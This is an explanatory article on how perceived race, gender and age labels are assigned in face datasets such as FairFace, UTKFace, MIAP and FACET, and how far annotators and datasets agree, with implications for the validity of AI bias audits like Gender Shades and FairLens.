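# Perceived race, gender and age labels in AI bias audits, and whether they are valid

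## What are perceived demographic labels, and why do bias audits use them?

A perceived demographic label is a race, gender or age category that someone assigns to another person based on a photograph, a name or a piece of writing. The person who assigns it, called an annotator, is usually a paid crowdsourcing worker who has never met the person they are labeling. Software can also assign these labels. A self-reported label is one that people give for themselves, such as their pronouns, ancestry or date of birth. Researchers use both kinds to test whether AI systems work equally well for different groups, but for photographs they mostly have to use perceived labels.

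A bias audit compares a model's errors, answers or outputs across groups. Suppose an auditor runs a face detector (a program that finds faces in pictures) on 1,000 portraits, 500 labeled "under 60" and 500 labeled "60 or over". The detector misses 10 faces in the younger group and 40 in the older one, so the error rates are 2% and 8%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The detector doesn't output ages, so without the labels the auditor could count the 50 missed faces but couldn't measure the gap. Labeling the same portraits differently could change the gap.

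Companies often lack the demographic labels they need for bias audits. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies. Nearly every company that collected its own data had gender and age, but few outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had race. One product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" Race data is scarcer partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, puts race, but not gender or age, in a specially protected category.

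### Where the labels come from

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) lists four usual sources of demographic labels for image data: self-report, human annotators, captions and automatic labelling.

Self-report is probably the most accurate of these, and it gives people some control over what others record about them. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, add that it can leave the most missing data, since many people will not share such details without a good reason. People who self-report also still have to fit categories chosen by others. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 200 datasets and found none that let people describe themselves in their own words.

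With photographs, the bigger obstacle is money. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, built FHIBE from photographs of people who agreed to take part and described themselves. They paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and published 10,318 of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, for a total of roughly $74 per published image. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers also worked on it at various points over two to three years. People in the images are closer to the camera and nearer the middle of the frame than in photographs scraped from the web, which probably helped models score better on FHIBE for many tasks. Auditors who pay for self-reported data may therefore also get an easier test.

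Human annotators can label existing pictures. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) labeled people in part of a large web-crawled collection. Software detected the people in each photograph, and the researchers removed bad detections by hand. Crowd workers then saw each person cropped from the scene, so that the background would not suggest an answer, and chose an age band, a gender, a skin tone and an ethnicity from fixed lists. Three workers judged each person, and the majority answer became the label. If all three differed, the label was "disagreement". The workers judged 35,347 people in total. According to Schumann and colleagues, three annotators per image is the norm.

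Perceived labels fill in nearly all the missing demographic data. Andrus and Villeneuve describe the resulting datasets as more complete but much less accurate than self-reported data, and they consider paid labelling too expensive for very large collections. Annotators cannot determine some characteristics, such as sexuality, from a photograph of a stranger's face. The people pictured have no say in the labelling and often don't know it is happening.

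Captions and other proxies cost much less, because the text already exists. If a caption contains "woman" or "her", a script can label the image female. Garcia and colleagues describe an earlier project that labelled 33,889 images this way and dropped any whose captions mentioned more than one gender. But the caption writers were describing a scene and had not been told to record anyone's gender. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) warns that such labels are likely to be inconsistent and to carry the writers' biases, and that auditors can study only the groups the original labels name. Captions hardly ever mention skin tone, for example.

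Automatic labellers are classifiers or other models that assign labels in place of human annotators. They scale better than any other method, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes predicted gender labels as one standard substitute when the real information is missing. But somebody has to label faces to train the classifier, so it can reproduce the problems in those labels. Most of these systems must also detect a face before they can classify it, and Schumann and colleagues note that detection can work better for some skin tones than for others. People the detector misses get no label and drop out of the audit. Fabris and colleagues found that dataset creators rarely report how accurate their automatic labels are.

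### Why scraped photographs lack self-report

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other image collections that researchers use for fairness tests and found that most were scraped from the web or derived from scraped collections. Only four mentioned consent from the people shown.

A scraped photograph comes with at most a line of text. In the collection that Garcia and colleagues used, the creators had replaced names with generic nouns, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". This makes sense for training a captioning model, but it removes a clue to who is pictured and could be asked how they identify. Even a name doesn't always make it possible to ask. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) assembled a test set of 80 much-photographed celebrities, described them as effectively unreachable for consent, and took their ethnicity from fan websites. A Creative Commons licence doesn't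 help, because it deals with copyright and doesn't record how the person in the picture identifies.

Some researchers choose wording that distinguishes perceived labels from how people identify. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes faces in FairFace, a public set of photographs labelled by crowd workers, as "black-annotated", where most papers would use "Black". The term is clumsy but accurate. Perceived labels are also more than an inferior substitute for self-reports. Andrus and Villeneuve see a good case for a small, carefully made set of perceived labels where people discriminate based on how someone looks.

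### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did the most to make this kind of comparison familiar. The US standards agency NIST had already reported in 2015 that nine gender classifiers did worse on female faces than on male ones. But NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked two existing test sets and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one and 86.2% in the other.

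They therefore built their own dataset from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high proportions of women in parliament, and their populations sit towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled gender and skin type. They based the gender labels on the politician's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and photograph, and used "female" and "male" to mean people perceived as women or men. A title is better evidence of gender than a face alone, but the labels still record perceived gender. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight.

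Buolamwini and Gebru chose to label faces by skin type rather than race. People who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin types, so testing a system on lighter-skinned Black faces would reveal little about how it handles darker ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time within them. They considered skin type a more precise visual label, and a relevant one because default camera settings favour lighter skin. They merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker" to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type. A face mislabelled between III and IV would still be put in the wrong group, but their choice of countries made the two groups more distinct.

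They then ran three commercial gender classifiers on the portraits in April and May 2017. These are the percentages of each group whose gender the software got wrong:

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy looked high, at 87.9% to 93.7%. But error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. Only splitting the results by both gender and skin type shows that darker-skinned women accounted for most of the errors. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so a comparison by skin type alone would have hidden which group it misclassified most.

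The gap might have come from photo quality, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent photographs and members of many skin types. The gap remained, and Microsoft's system misclassified only darker-skinned women there. Buolamwini and Gebru were still cautious about the cause. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and a skin type label can't separate these factors from skin color itself.

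Those numbers describe products that are long gone. By October 2019, when Raji and colleagues tested newer systems, the gap in gender classification between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen to 0.25 points at Microsoft. It was 0.5 points at Amazon, which a follow-up audit had covered, and 19.1 points at Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named. On age estimation, which those audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Companies seem to have fixed what auditors had publicly measured and not much else. Meanwhile, several legislative proposals treated results like those of Gender Shades as a possible condition for approving facial analysis products. Raji's team, which included Buolamwini and Gebru, argued against this. They thought an audit could justify stopping a product, but a good score could not by itself justify using one.

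### Reliability and validity

Suppose ten annotators look at a photograph of a 52-year-old man who looks young for his age, and all ten put him in the "30–39" band. The label is highly reliable, because repeated labelling of the same item gives the same answer. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what it is supposed to stand for, so it depends on the purpose. The label is not a valid measure of the man's age, because it is off by more than a decade, but it is correct if the auditor wants to know how old strangers think he is.

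The distinction matters because reliability is much easier to check than validity. An auditor can calculate agreement from the labels themselves, but checking validity requires outside information, such as a birth date or the person's own description, which seldom comes with scraped photographs. Schumann and colleagues observe that agreement between annotators is typically the only available sign of label quality. It can be misleading when the annotators have a lot in common. Garcia and colleagues found more agreement on ethnicity than they expected for such a subjective attribute, and suspected that this was because their workers had similar backgrounds, with almost three-quarters from the United States. When Schumann and colleagues recruited annotators in five countries to judge skin tone, those within a country agreed closely with one another, but the labels differed systematically between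 countries. Recruiting in only one of those countries would not have revealed this difference.

### What an audit of "values" tests

Audits of large models often go beyond error rates, and people then start to talk about the model's values. Here, "values" refers only to whether a model describes, depicts or treats groups of people differently. Auditors test this by observing outputs, which doesn't settle whether anything inside the model counts as a value.

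To audit descriptions, an auditor shows photographs to a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and compares its output across groups. Xiang and colleagues did this with two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, grouping people by their self-reported pronouns. CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of the people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. When prompted to say why someone was likeable, BLIP-2 often produced answers such as "because she is a woman". Audits more often use perceived labels that others have collected than self-reported ones. For example, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), which tests how such models link healthcare professions to race and gender, relies on FairFace's labels.

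Treatment covers the quality of service people get, as in Gender Shades, and the decisions made about them, such as whether a model rates the same job application differently under another name. Depiction covers the pictures a model makes. An auditor might request a hundred images of a surgeon and count how many show women. Self-report is impossible here because the surgeons do not exist, so someone has to judge their gender from the images.

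## How do annotators label faces by race, gender and age?

A face's label depends on how someone chose the photographs, cropped the faces and wrote the list of possible answers before any annotator saw it. FairFace, a public set of 108,501 faces used in some of the audits above, is a good example because Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021) describe most of these steps.

### From a photograph to a label in FairFace

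Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their images from a large public collection of Flickr photographs, and some from Twitter and newspapers. They ran a face detector over the pictures and kept faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels. Suppose a friend posts a holiday picture of a 34-year-old Filipino man on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence. His face could be included only if the detector found it and it met the minimum size.

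In Kärkkäinen and Joo's dataset, perceived race influenced which faces were included as well as which group each face joined. Annotators first labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random, and Kärkkäinen and Joo used those labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many faces they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. As a result, the White faces probably come from different countries than most of the others, with different cameras, clothes and backgrounds, and an audit could mistake some of the effects of these differences for an effect of race.

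Software then cut out each face and straightened it. Kärkkäinen and Joo offer two versions for download, one cropped tightly around the face and one with a wider margin. They do not say whether the annotators saw only a crop or the whole photograph, which would have given them many more clues.

Kärkkäinen and Joo started with racial categories from the US census: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American and Latino. They divided these into groups that they thought "look clearly distinct", and dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few. That left White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They treat Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, but acknowledge that many consider it an ethnicity and that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be Latino. Such a person fits two of the seven categories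 but gets only one race label. Gender has two options, and age has nine bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over.

For FairFace, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, judged each face. If at least two of them agreed, their answer became the label. If two workers thought a Southeast Asian man looked Latino and only the third thought he looked Southeast Asian, his FairFace label would be Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo treated two-to-one votes as "ground truth", just as they did unanimous ones.

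When all three workers gave different answers, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the face to three more and discarded it if they did not agree either. They do not report how many faces they discarded. These are the faces strangers find hardest to classify, and they probably include many people of mixed ancestry, so we will learn little from an audit that uses FairFace about how a model treats such people.

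Gender is different because three people choosing between two options always produce a majority. If Kärkkäinen and Joo applied the majority rule to each attribute separately, as it seems they did, they could not have excluded any face for ambiguous gender. But when they used FairFace to test commercial gender classifiers, they left out everyone under 20 because they often could not determine the gender for certain. The dataset still gives other users a male or female label for each of those children and teenagers.

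Kärkkäinen and Joo considered the labels noisy even after the vote, so they trained a model on them, ran it over the same faces, and rechecked by hand every face where the model's prediction differed from the workers' label. This is a sensible way to find careless answers, but it's much worse at finding mistakes that many workers share. If workers often take Filipino men for Latino, the model will probably learn to do the same, and nobody will recheck those faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo do not report who did the rechecking or how many labels changed.

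Kärkkäinen and Joo don't report where the workers lived or what instructions they read. The task is also slightly unclear, because they wrote in the 2019 version of the paper that workers "verify" the race, gender and age group of each face, but changed the word to "annotate" in the 2021 version. This may be only a change of wording. But if the workers were checking a suggested answer, some would have accepted it without much thought, and three matching labels would be weaker evidence than they appear.

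### UTKFace: software first, then a person

Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) made the first estimates of age and gender in UTKFace, another popular set of faces, from captions or with age-estimation software. They needed the pictures for *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, which describes a system that makes faces look older or younger. Existing collections had few babies or very old people, so they searched Bing and Google for terms such as "baby", "teenager" and "15 years old".

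The released dataset has more than 20,000 images. According to AICIP, the research group that hosts it, an algorithm called DEX estimated the age, gender and race labels, and "a human annotator" double-checked them. It sounds like one person checked each face, and they may well have seen the algorithm's answer before giving their own.

DEX estimates age from a cropped image of a face. In *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool trained it on photographs of celebrities, whose ages they calculated from the date of birth and the year of the picture. They released one version that estimates a person's real age and another that estimates how old the person looks to others. AICIP does not specify which version it used, so an age in UTKFace could be an estimate of either. The race labels are even harder to trace, because Rothe and colleagues offer models for age and gender but not race.

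UTKFace stores the labels in the name of each image file. A name that begins with "52_0_1" labels the person as 52 years old, male and Black. The ages don't come from birth certificates, but readers could assume they do, because each age is an exact number and the file name doesn't show its source. The race codes are White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", which includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. Checkers who thought the man in the holiday picture looked Southeast Asian would label him "Asian", while those who thought he looked Latino would label him "Others".

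AICIP's page gives no error rate for its automatic labels, an omission that Fabris and colleagues found to be usual for labels of this kind. AICIP asks users to get in touch if they find anything inaccurate.

### Letting annotators answer "unknown"

Gender labels can determine whether a person is in the data at all. Open Images is a collection of about nine million photographs in which annotators drew boxes around objects and people. An image classifier first proposed labels, such as "person", "woman" or "suit", and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes, but only for the most specific labels. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture with the confirmed labels "person", "woman" and "suit". Annotators boxed the woman and the suits but not the men wearing them, because the label "man"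 had not been proposed. In a wedding photograph, the bride has a box but the groom doesn't. Someone whose gender the annotators couldn't determine might get no box even when all the labels were available.

To fix this, Schumann and colleagues made MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), a new set of labels for part of Open Images. Annotators first drew a box around every person, then recorded each person's perceived gender presentation and age range. No classifier suggested the answers. Almost 100,000 of the new boxes had no counterpart in Open Images, according to *Data Cards* (2022), which describes a standard form for documenting datasets and uses MIAP as an example. MIAP has about 454,000 boxes, so more than a fifth of the people in it had no box before.

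MIAP annotators could also mark gender presentation or age range as unknown, and they often did. They placed 51.4% of people in the middle age range and 6.3% in the young one, which leaves over 40% as older or unknown. The unknown labels probably reflect how much the annotators could see, since Open Images contains many small, distant or half-hidden figures. The documentation describes the gender labels as perceived, not self-reported.

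*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a Meta test set with 32,000 images and 50,000 people, took the same approach further. Its annotators were hired in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, and had to pass a training stage. For gender, they chose between more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, and attributes outside the gender binary. The age groups were under 25, 25 to 65, and over 65. Annotators could mark "cannot be determined" for any attribute, and the final label was "unknown" for the gender presentation of 11% of people and the age group of 21%. Only 95 people were labeled as outside the gender binary.

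FACET has labels for perceived skin tone but none for race. Gustafson and colleagues argue that race is not visually salient, and that people can find it distressing when others get their race wrong. Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace on the opposite view, that its seven race groups are visibly distinct. For skin tone, three annotators judged each person, and FACET reports how often they chose each tone, so users can see where they differed. Each gender or age label seems to come from one annotator. These annotators had more training than typical crowd workers, but without a second label, users can't check for disagreement.

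| Dataset | Who assigned the labels | Gender options | Race or skin tone | Age | Can annotators answer "unknown"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Three crowd workers, with a recheck where a model disagreed | Male, female | Seven races | Nine bands | No such option described |
| UTKFace | An algorithm, with a check by a person | Male, female | Five race codes | Exact year | No |
| MIAP | Annotators, with no suggestions from a classifier | Predominantly feminine or masculine presentation | Neither | Three ranges | Yes |
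| FACET | Trained annotators in six countries | More stereotypically female or male attributes, or outside the binary | Skin tone | Three groups | Yes |

An "unknown" option makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but people marked unknown are left out when an auditor compares men with women. Many of them are small, blurred or partly hidden, and detectors are most likely to miss such people. Leaving them out may therefore make the model look better than it is. Forcing annotators to choose keeps everyone in the audit but mixes guesses with confident answers. Reporting results for the unknown group separately seems better than either approach, and both MIAP and FACET make this possible.

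### How much do dataset creators document?

FairFace is better documented than most older face datasets. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. Of these databases, 34 had no information on race or gender, and 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 labelled individual images by gender, and 15 of those also labelled them by race.

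Scheuerman and colleagues found that database creators gave a source or justification for their race categories in 3 of 15 databases and for their gender categories in 2 of 33. Creators described how they assigned the labels in only 6 of 15 databases for race and 4 of 33 for gender, even though the researchers counted any explanation, however short. The same creators often wrote at length about lighting and camera angles. The researchers did not count how many creators described their annotators, but they recommend that creators do so because annotators' backgrounds affect how they classify other people.

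The categories varied widely. One database had two racial groups, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for other women. Nearly all the gender labels were binary. MORPH's creators, who used photographs from public records, were unusually open about their difficulties. They found 33 people whose recorded race differed between images, and settled each case by majority, by looking at the pictures together, or by changing the label to "Other" when they couldn't guess.

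Scheuerman and colleagues found no consistent scheme for race. A year later, *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reported that a standard one was emerging, and studied it in four datasets built for fairness research. Both findings could be right, since the categories in newer datasets often have to match those in older ones. For instance, Kärkkäinen and Joo reduced their seven race categories to White, Black, Asian and Indian when they compared FairFace with UTKFace. Shared categories make results easier to compare, but they aren't evidence that annotators can recognise the groups from a face.

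### Old labels in new audits

Once a dataset is public, other researchers can use its labels for years without labeling the faces again. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, September 2026) tested how eight vision-language models judge people in hiring, legal and healthcare settings. The researchers showed each model 1,505 faces from UTKFace and asked 69 questions about every face, such as whether the person looked like a security threat. Most of the questions can't be answered from a face, so a good model should decline to guess.

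Khazaie and colleagues took the gender, race and age labels from UTKFace unchanged. They say so, and list the binary genders and broad racial groups as limitations, but they don't mention that an algorithm, DEX, estimated the labels before someone checked them. They chose real faces over computer-generated ones to measure fairness on "genuine demographic variation", but their demographic groups depend on these estimated labels. The estimated ages also determined which faces they included, because they kept only people labelled 25 to 65. Their "senior" group is 110 people whom UTKFace lists as 60 to 65, so an error of a few years could move someone into that group or out of the study.

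The word "perceived" can disappear from descriptions of these labels without anyone being careless. Kärkkäinen and Joo's 2019 version of the FairFace paper includes the sentence "Race is not a discrete concept", which is missing from the same passage in the 2021 version. The summary in the *Dataset Card for FairFace*, which accompanies a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists race, gender and age labels but not who assigned them. Even Gustafson and colleagues, who write "perceived" throughout their own work, put "apparent or self-reported" attributes under one heading when they compare FACET with other datasets, so readers can see that FairFace has race labels but not where they came from.

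Dropping the word "perceived" changes the claim. Suppose three crowd workers label faces by appearance, choosing from a fixed list, and a model gives worse answers about the people they label Black. Reporting that the model "gave worse answers about Black people" replaces the workers' perception with a claim about who is Black. The finding about perceived race may still be more useful, since a model given only a photograph can respond only to what the photograph shows. But readers need to know whether a finding is about perceived race or actual race, and whether the label came from a close vote or an algorithm's estimate.

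One FairLens result could depend on the label of a single face. On healthcare questions, a model called InternVL3 gave adverse answers, such as describing the person as sick, for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian ones, a ninefold difference. There were 171 faces labelled Asian and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer, so if the rate pools all six, 0.1% is about one answer out of 1,026. Relabelling that face would leave the Asian group with no adverse answers. Khazaie and colleagues designed their questions to work with any labelled set of faces, so another team could repeat the test on FHIBE, where the people in the photographs described themselves.

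## How far do annotators and datasets agree?

A two-to-one vote in FairFace could mean that one worker was careless or that people see the face differently, and a single face isn't enough to tell which. Across a whole dataset, it is easy to calculate the percentage of faces to which two annotators give the same label. But annotators would sometimes agree even if they were guessing, especially when one label is much more common than the others.

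Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two annotators each label 50 of 100 portraits "male" and the rest "female", and they agree on 90 portraits. If they had answered at random in these proportions, both would have said "male" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the portraits and "female" for another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

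Now suppose the portraits show a company's engineers, and each annotator answers "male" 90 times. They still agree on 90 portraits, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If each had answered "male" 95 times and they still agreed on 90 portraits, kappa would be about −0.05.

The labels really are worse for an audit, so this is not just a quirk of the formula. In the balanced set, at least one annotator answered "female" for 55 portraits, and both did for 45 of them. Among the engineers, the figures were 15 and 5. In the last case, the annotators agreed on 90% of the portraits but never both answered "female" for the same one.

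That version of kappa is for two annotators. Most of the studies below use Fleiss' kappa, which works for larger groups. It counts how many pairs of annotators agree on each item and calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels combined.

The web photographs that Garcia and colleagues used are a fairly realistic test. Three workers labelled each person, with a kappa of 0.89 for gender, 0.44 for age, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for skin tone. All three chose the same ethnicity for 50.9% of people, and exactly two did for another 39.2%, so two workers agreed about 64% of the time on average. But about five in eight people were labelled White, so workers choosing labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 39% of the time.

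### Why some studies report much higher agreement

Two recent studies of generated images report higher kappas for race:

| Study | Images | Annotators | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | People in web photographs | Three crowd workers per person | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Raza and colleagues | About 500 generated pictures of people at work | At least two of four experts per image | 0.82 | 0.74 | Not labelled |
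| Taati and colleagues | Generated portraits | Two people | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, for pictures of chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science, media and journalism. They agreed on gender no more than Garcia's crowd workers did, so expertise probably doesn't explain their higher agreement on race. The categories may explain more of it, because fewer options leave fewer ways to disagree. Raza and colleagues reported results only for Asian, Black and White people, leaving out rarer labels such as Latino and Middle Eastern, while Garcia's workers chose among eight ethnic groups.

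Small teams can also develop shared habits more easily than large ones. Raza's annotators settled disagreements by discussion, and discussing one ambiguous face may well lead people to judge the next one alike. This helps consistency but makes kappa a poor guide to whether four other people would choose the same labels.

The faces in the third study were unusually easy to label, so perfect agreement on age and gender is about what one would expect. *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) presents SynPAIN, a dataset for testing software that detects pain from facial expressions. The researchers asked an image generator for a neutral and an expressive portrait of each of 5,355 people. Everyone was meant to be either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93, so annotators choosing between "young" and "old" should have seen no middle-aged faces. The prompts specified gender, varied race mainly through nationalities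 such as "Dutch" or "Nigerian", and excluded hats, glasses, scarves and turbans. The researchers then removed pictures that didn't match the prompt or looked unrealistic.

Annotators can agree on a race other than the intended one, and kappa still counts this as agreement. SynPAIN has five racial groups of similar size, so a kappa of 0.92 for race means that the two annotators agreed on about 94% of faces. But one annotator's answers matched the race in the prompt on only 93.0% of faces, and the other's on 90.5%. They can't both have matched it on more than 90.5%, so they must have agreed on a different race on roughly 3% or more. The generator may have produced some faces that didn't look as intended.

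Discarding difficult faces can guarantee high agreement. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a study of synthetic voices, had 130 people judge the race of 75 candidate faces. The researchers accepted a face only if at least 90% of participants chose the intended race and no other, or more than 85% if the face had over 15 judgements. One rejected face, a candidate for the White group, received 16 votes for Hispanic or Latino, 12 for White and one for Pacific Islander. Kappa calculated on the accepted faces alone would be excellent, but mostly because of the selection rule.

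### Do datasets agree with one another?

Annotators within one project share the same instructions and answer options, so a tougher test is whether a different team would assign the same labels. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had three crowd workers relabel each of 1,000 FairFace images. The new labels matched the published ones only 76% of the time, even though the researchers had reduced the seven races to Black, White and everyone else. Workers could also answer "cannot determine", which accounts for some of the mismatches. On the other hand, the researchers had already rejected workers who failed a hidden test on obvious faces.

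Maluleke and colleagues also trained a classifier, largely on FairFace, that matched the published labels 84% of the time. They describe it as outperforming the human annotators. But it had no "cannot determine" option, and it had been trained on thousands of other FairFace labels. It may have learned how FairFace's workers tend to label faces, which the new workers had no way of knowing.

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on each of four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). All four datasets have categories for Black, White, Asian and South Asian people, although some call the last "Indian". Running the four classifiers on the same face gives a rough idea of how each dataset's annotators would have labelled it.

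Khan and Fu cropped and aligned all the faces in the same way, trained each classifier on 80% of its dataset, and tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other datasets. These are the percentages of faces for which its answer matched the label:

| Trained on | Faces in dataset | Own dataset | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 90.3 | 72.2 |
| RFW | 40,573 | 93.0 | 80.8 |
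| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9 | 76.5 |

Every classifier did worse outside its own dataset, by an average of 4 to 18 percentage points. They still did far better than the roughly 25% that guessing would achieve with four equally common categories, so the datasets have a lot in common.

Different ideas about race explain only part of the loss. BFW's 20,000 images show only 800 people, and its classifier may have done well on BFW partly because it had been trained on other photographs of the same people. Some datasets also have pictures that are harder to classify. FairFace's classifier matched 87.0% of the labels in RFW, more than in FairFace, and LAOFIW's classifier did better on both BFW and RFW than on its own dataset.

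Khan and Fu recognised that the classifiers might disagree because each was trained on too few kinds of face. To test this, they split each dataset into three parts, trained a classifier on each part, and had the three label faces from another dataset. If a shortage of examples were the main problem, these classifiers should have disagreed more than the original four, since each had only a third as many training faces. On average they agreed more. On FairFace images, for example, the classifiers from a single split dataset had an average kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the four trained on whole datasets. The exception was LAOFIW, whose three classifiers agreed less than the original four on every dataset they labelled. LAOFIW is by far the smallest of the four datasets, so a shortage of faces could well be the reason.

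Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules for assigning race. The experiment makes small samples a less likely explanation, but three random parts of one dataset share both their annotators' habits and their sources, with similar cameras, countries and kinds of people. Classifiers trained on them might agree because of the shared sources, even if every dataset's annotators had followed identical rules.

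The classifiers disagreed about some people more than others. BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether the classifiers were confused by particular people or by the occasional odd picture. With 25 pictures of someone, the four classifiers give 100 answers. For some people nearly all the answers were the same, while for others the classifiers disagreed in picture after picture, so an auditor couldn't fix the problem by choosing a better photograph.

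### Does high agreement reflect a stereotype?

The classifiers agreed more about some races than others. Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. To find out why, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups from the web, using pictures of public figures, festivals and travel photography, and had the same four classifiers judge them:

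| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

Khan and Fu argue that the datasets agree on who is Black because they all contain a narrow, stereotypical selection of Black faces. Their best evidence is the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians. Most of the African diaspora in the United States has roots in West or Central Africa, so datasets that draw heavily on American photographs may include few East Africans. An audit could then report good results for "Black" faces without testing many faces like those of Ethiopians.

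These kappas depend on how chance agreement is set, which Khan and Fu don't report. They calculated kappa separately within each group. The usual formula estimates chance agreement from the labels themselves, so kappa can be low when nearly everyone in a group gets the same label, even if the classifiers almost always agree. Suppose all four classifiers label 32 of the 34 Koreans "Asian", and three of the four do so for each of the other two. Observed agreement and chance agreement are then both about 97%, so kappa is roughly −0.01. If chance agreement is instead fixed at 25%, because there are four categories, the same labels give a kappa of 0.96.

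That is the figure Khan and Fu report for Koreans, so they may have used a fixed or nearly fixed value. If so, their kappas only rescale raw agreement. Two classifiers would agree about 97% of the time on a Korean face, 92% on a Gambian one, 69% on an Ethiopian one and 51% on a Balochi one. We can still compare the groups with one another, but not with Garcia's kappa of 0.41, which uses a different baseline.

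The answer options alone could explain some of the low scores. The Baloch live mainly where Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan meet, and the four categories have no Middle Eastern option. Classifiers that have to choose between White and South Asian for a Baloch face may disagree because neither fits. This is a good argument against the categories, but it doesn't show whether the datasets contain stereotypical faces.

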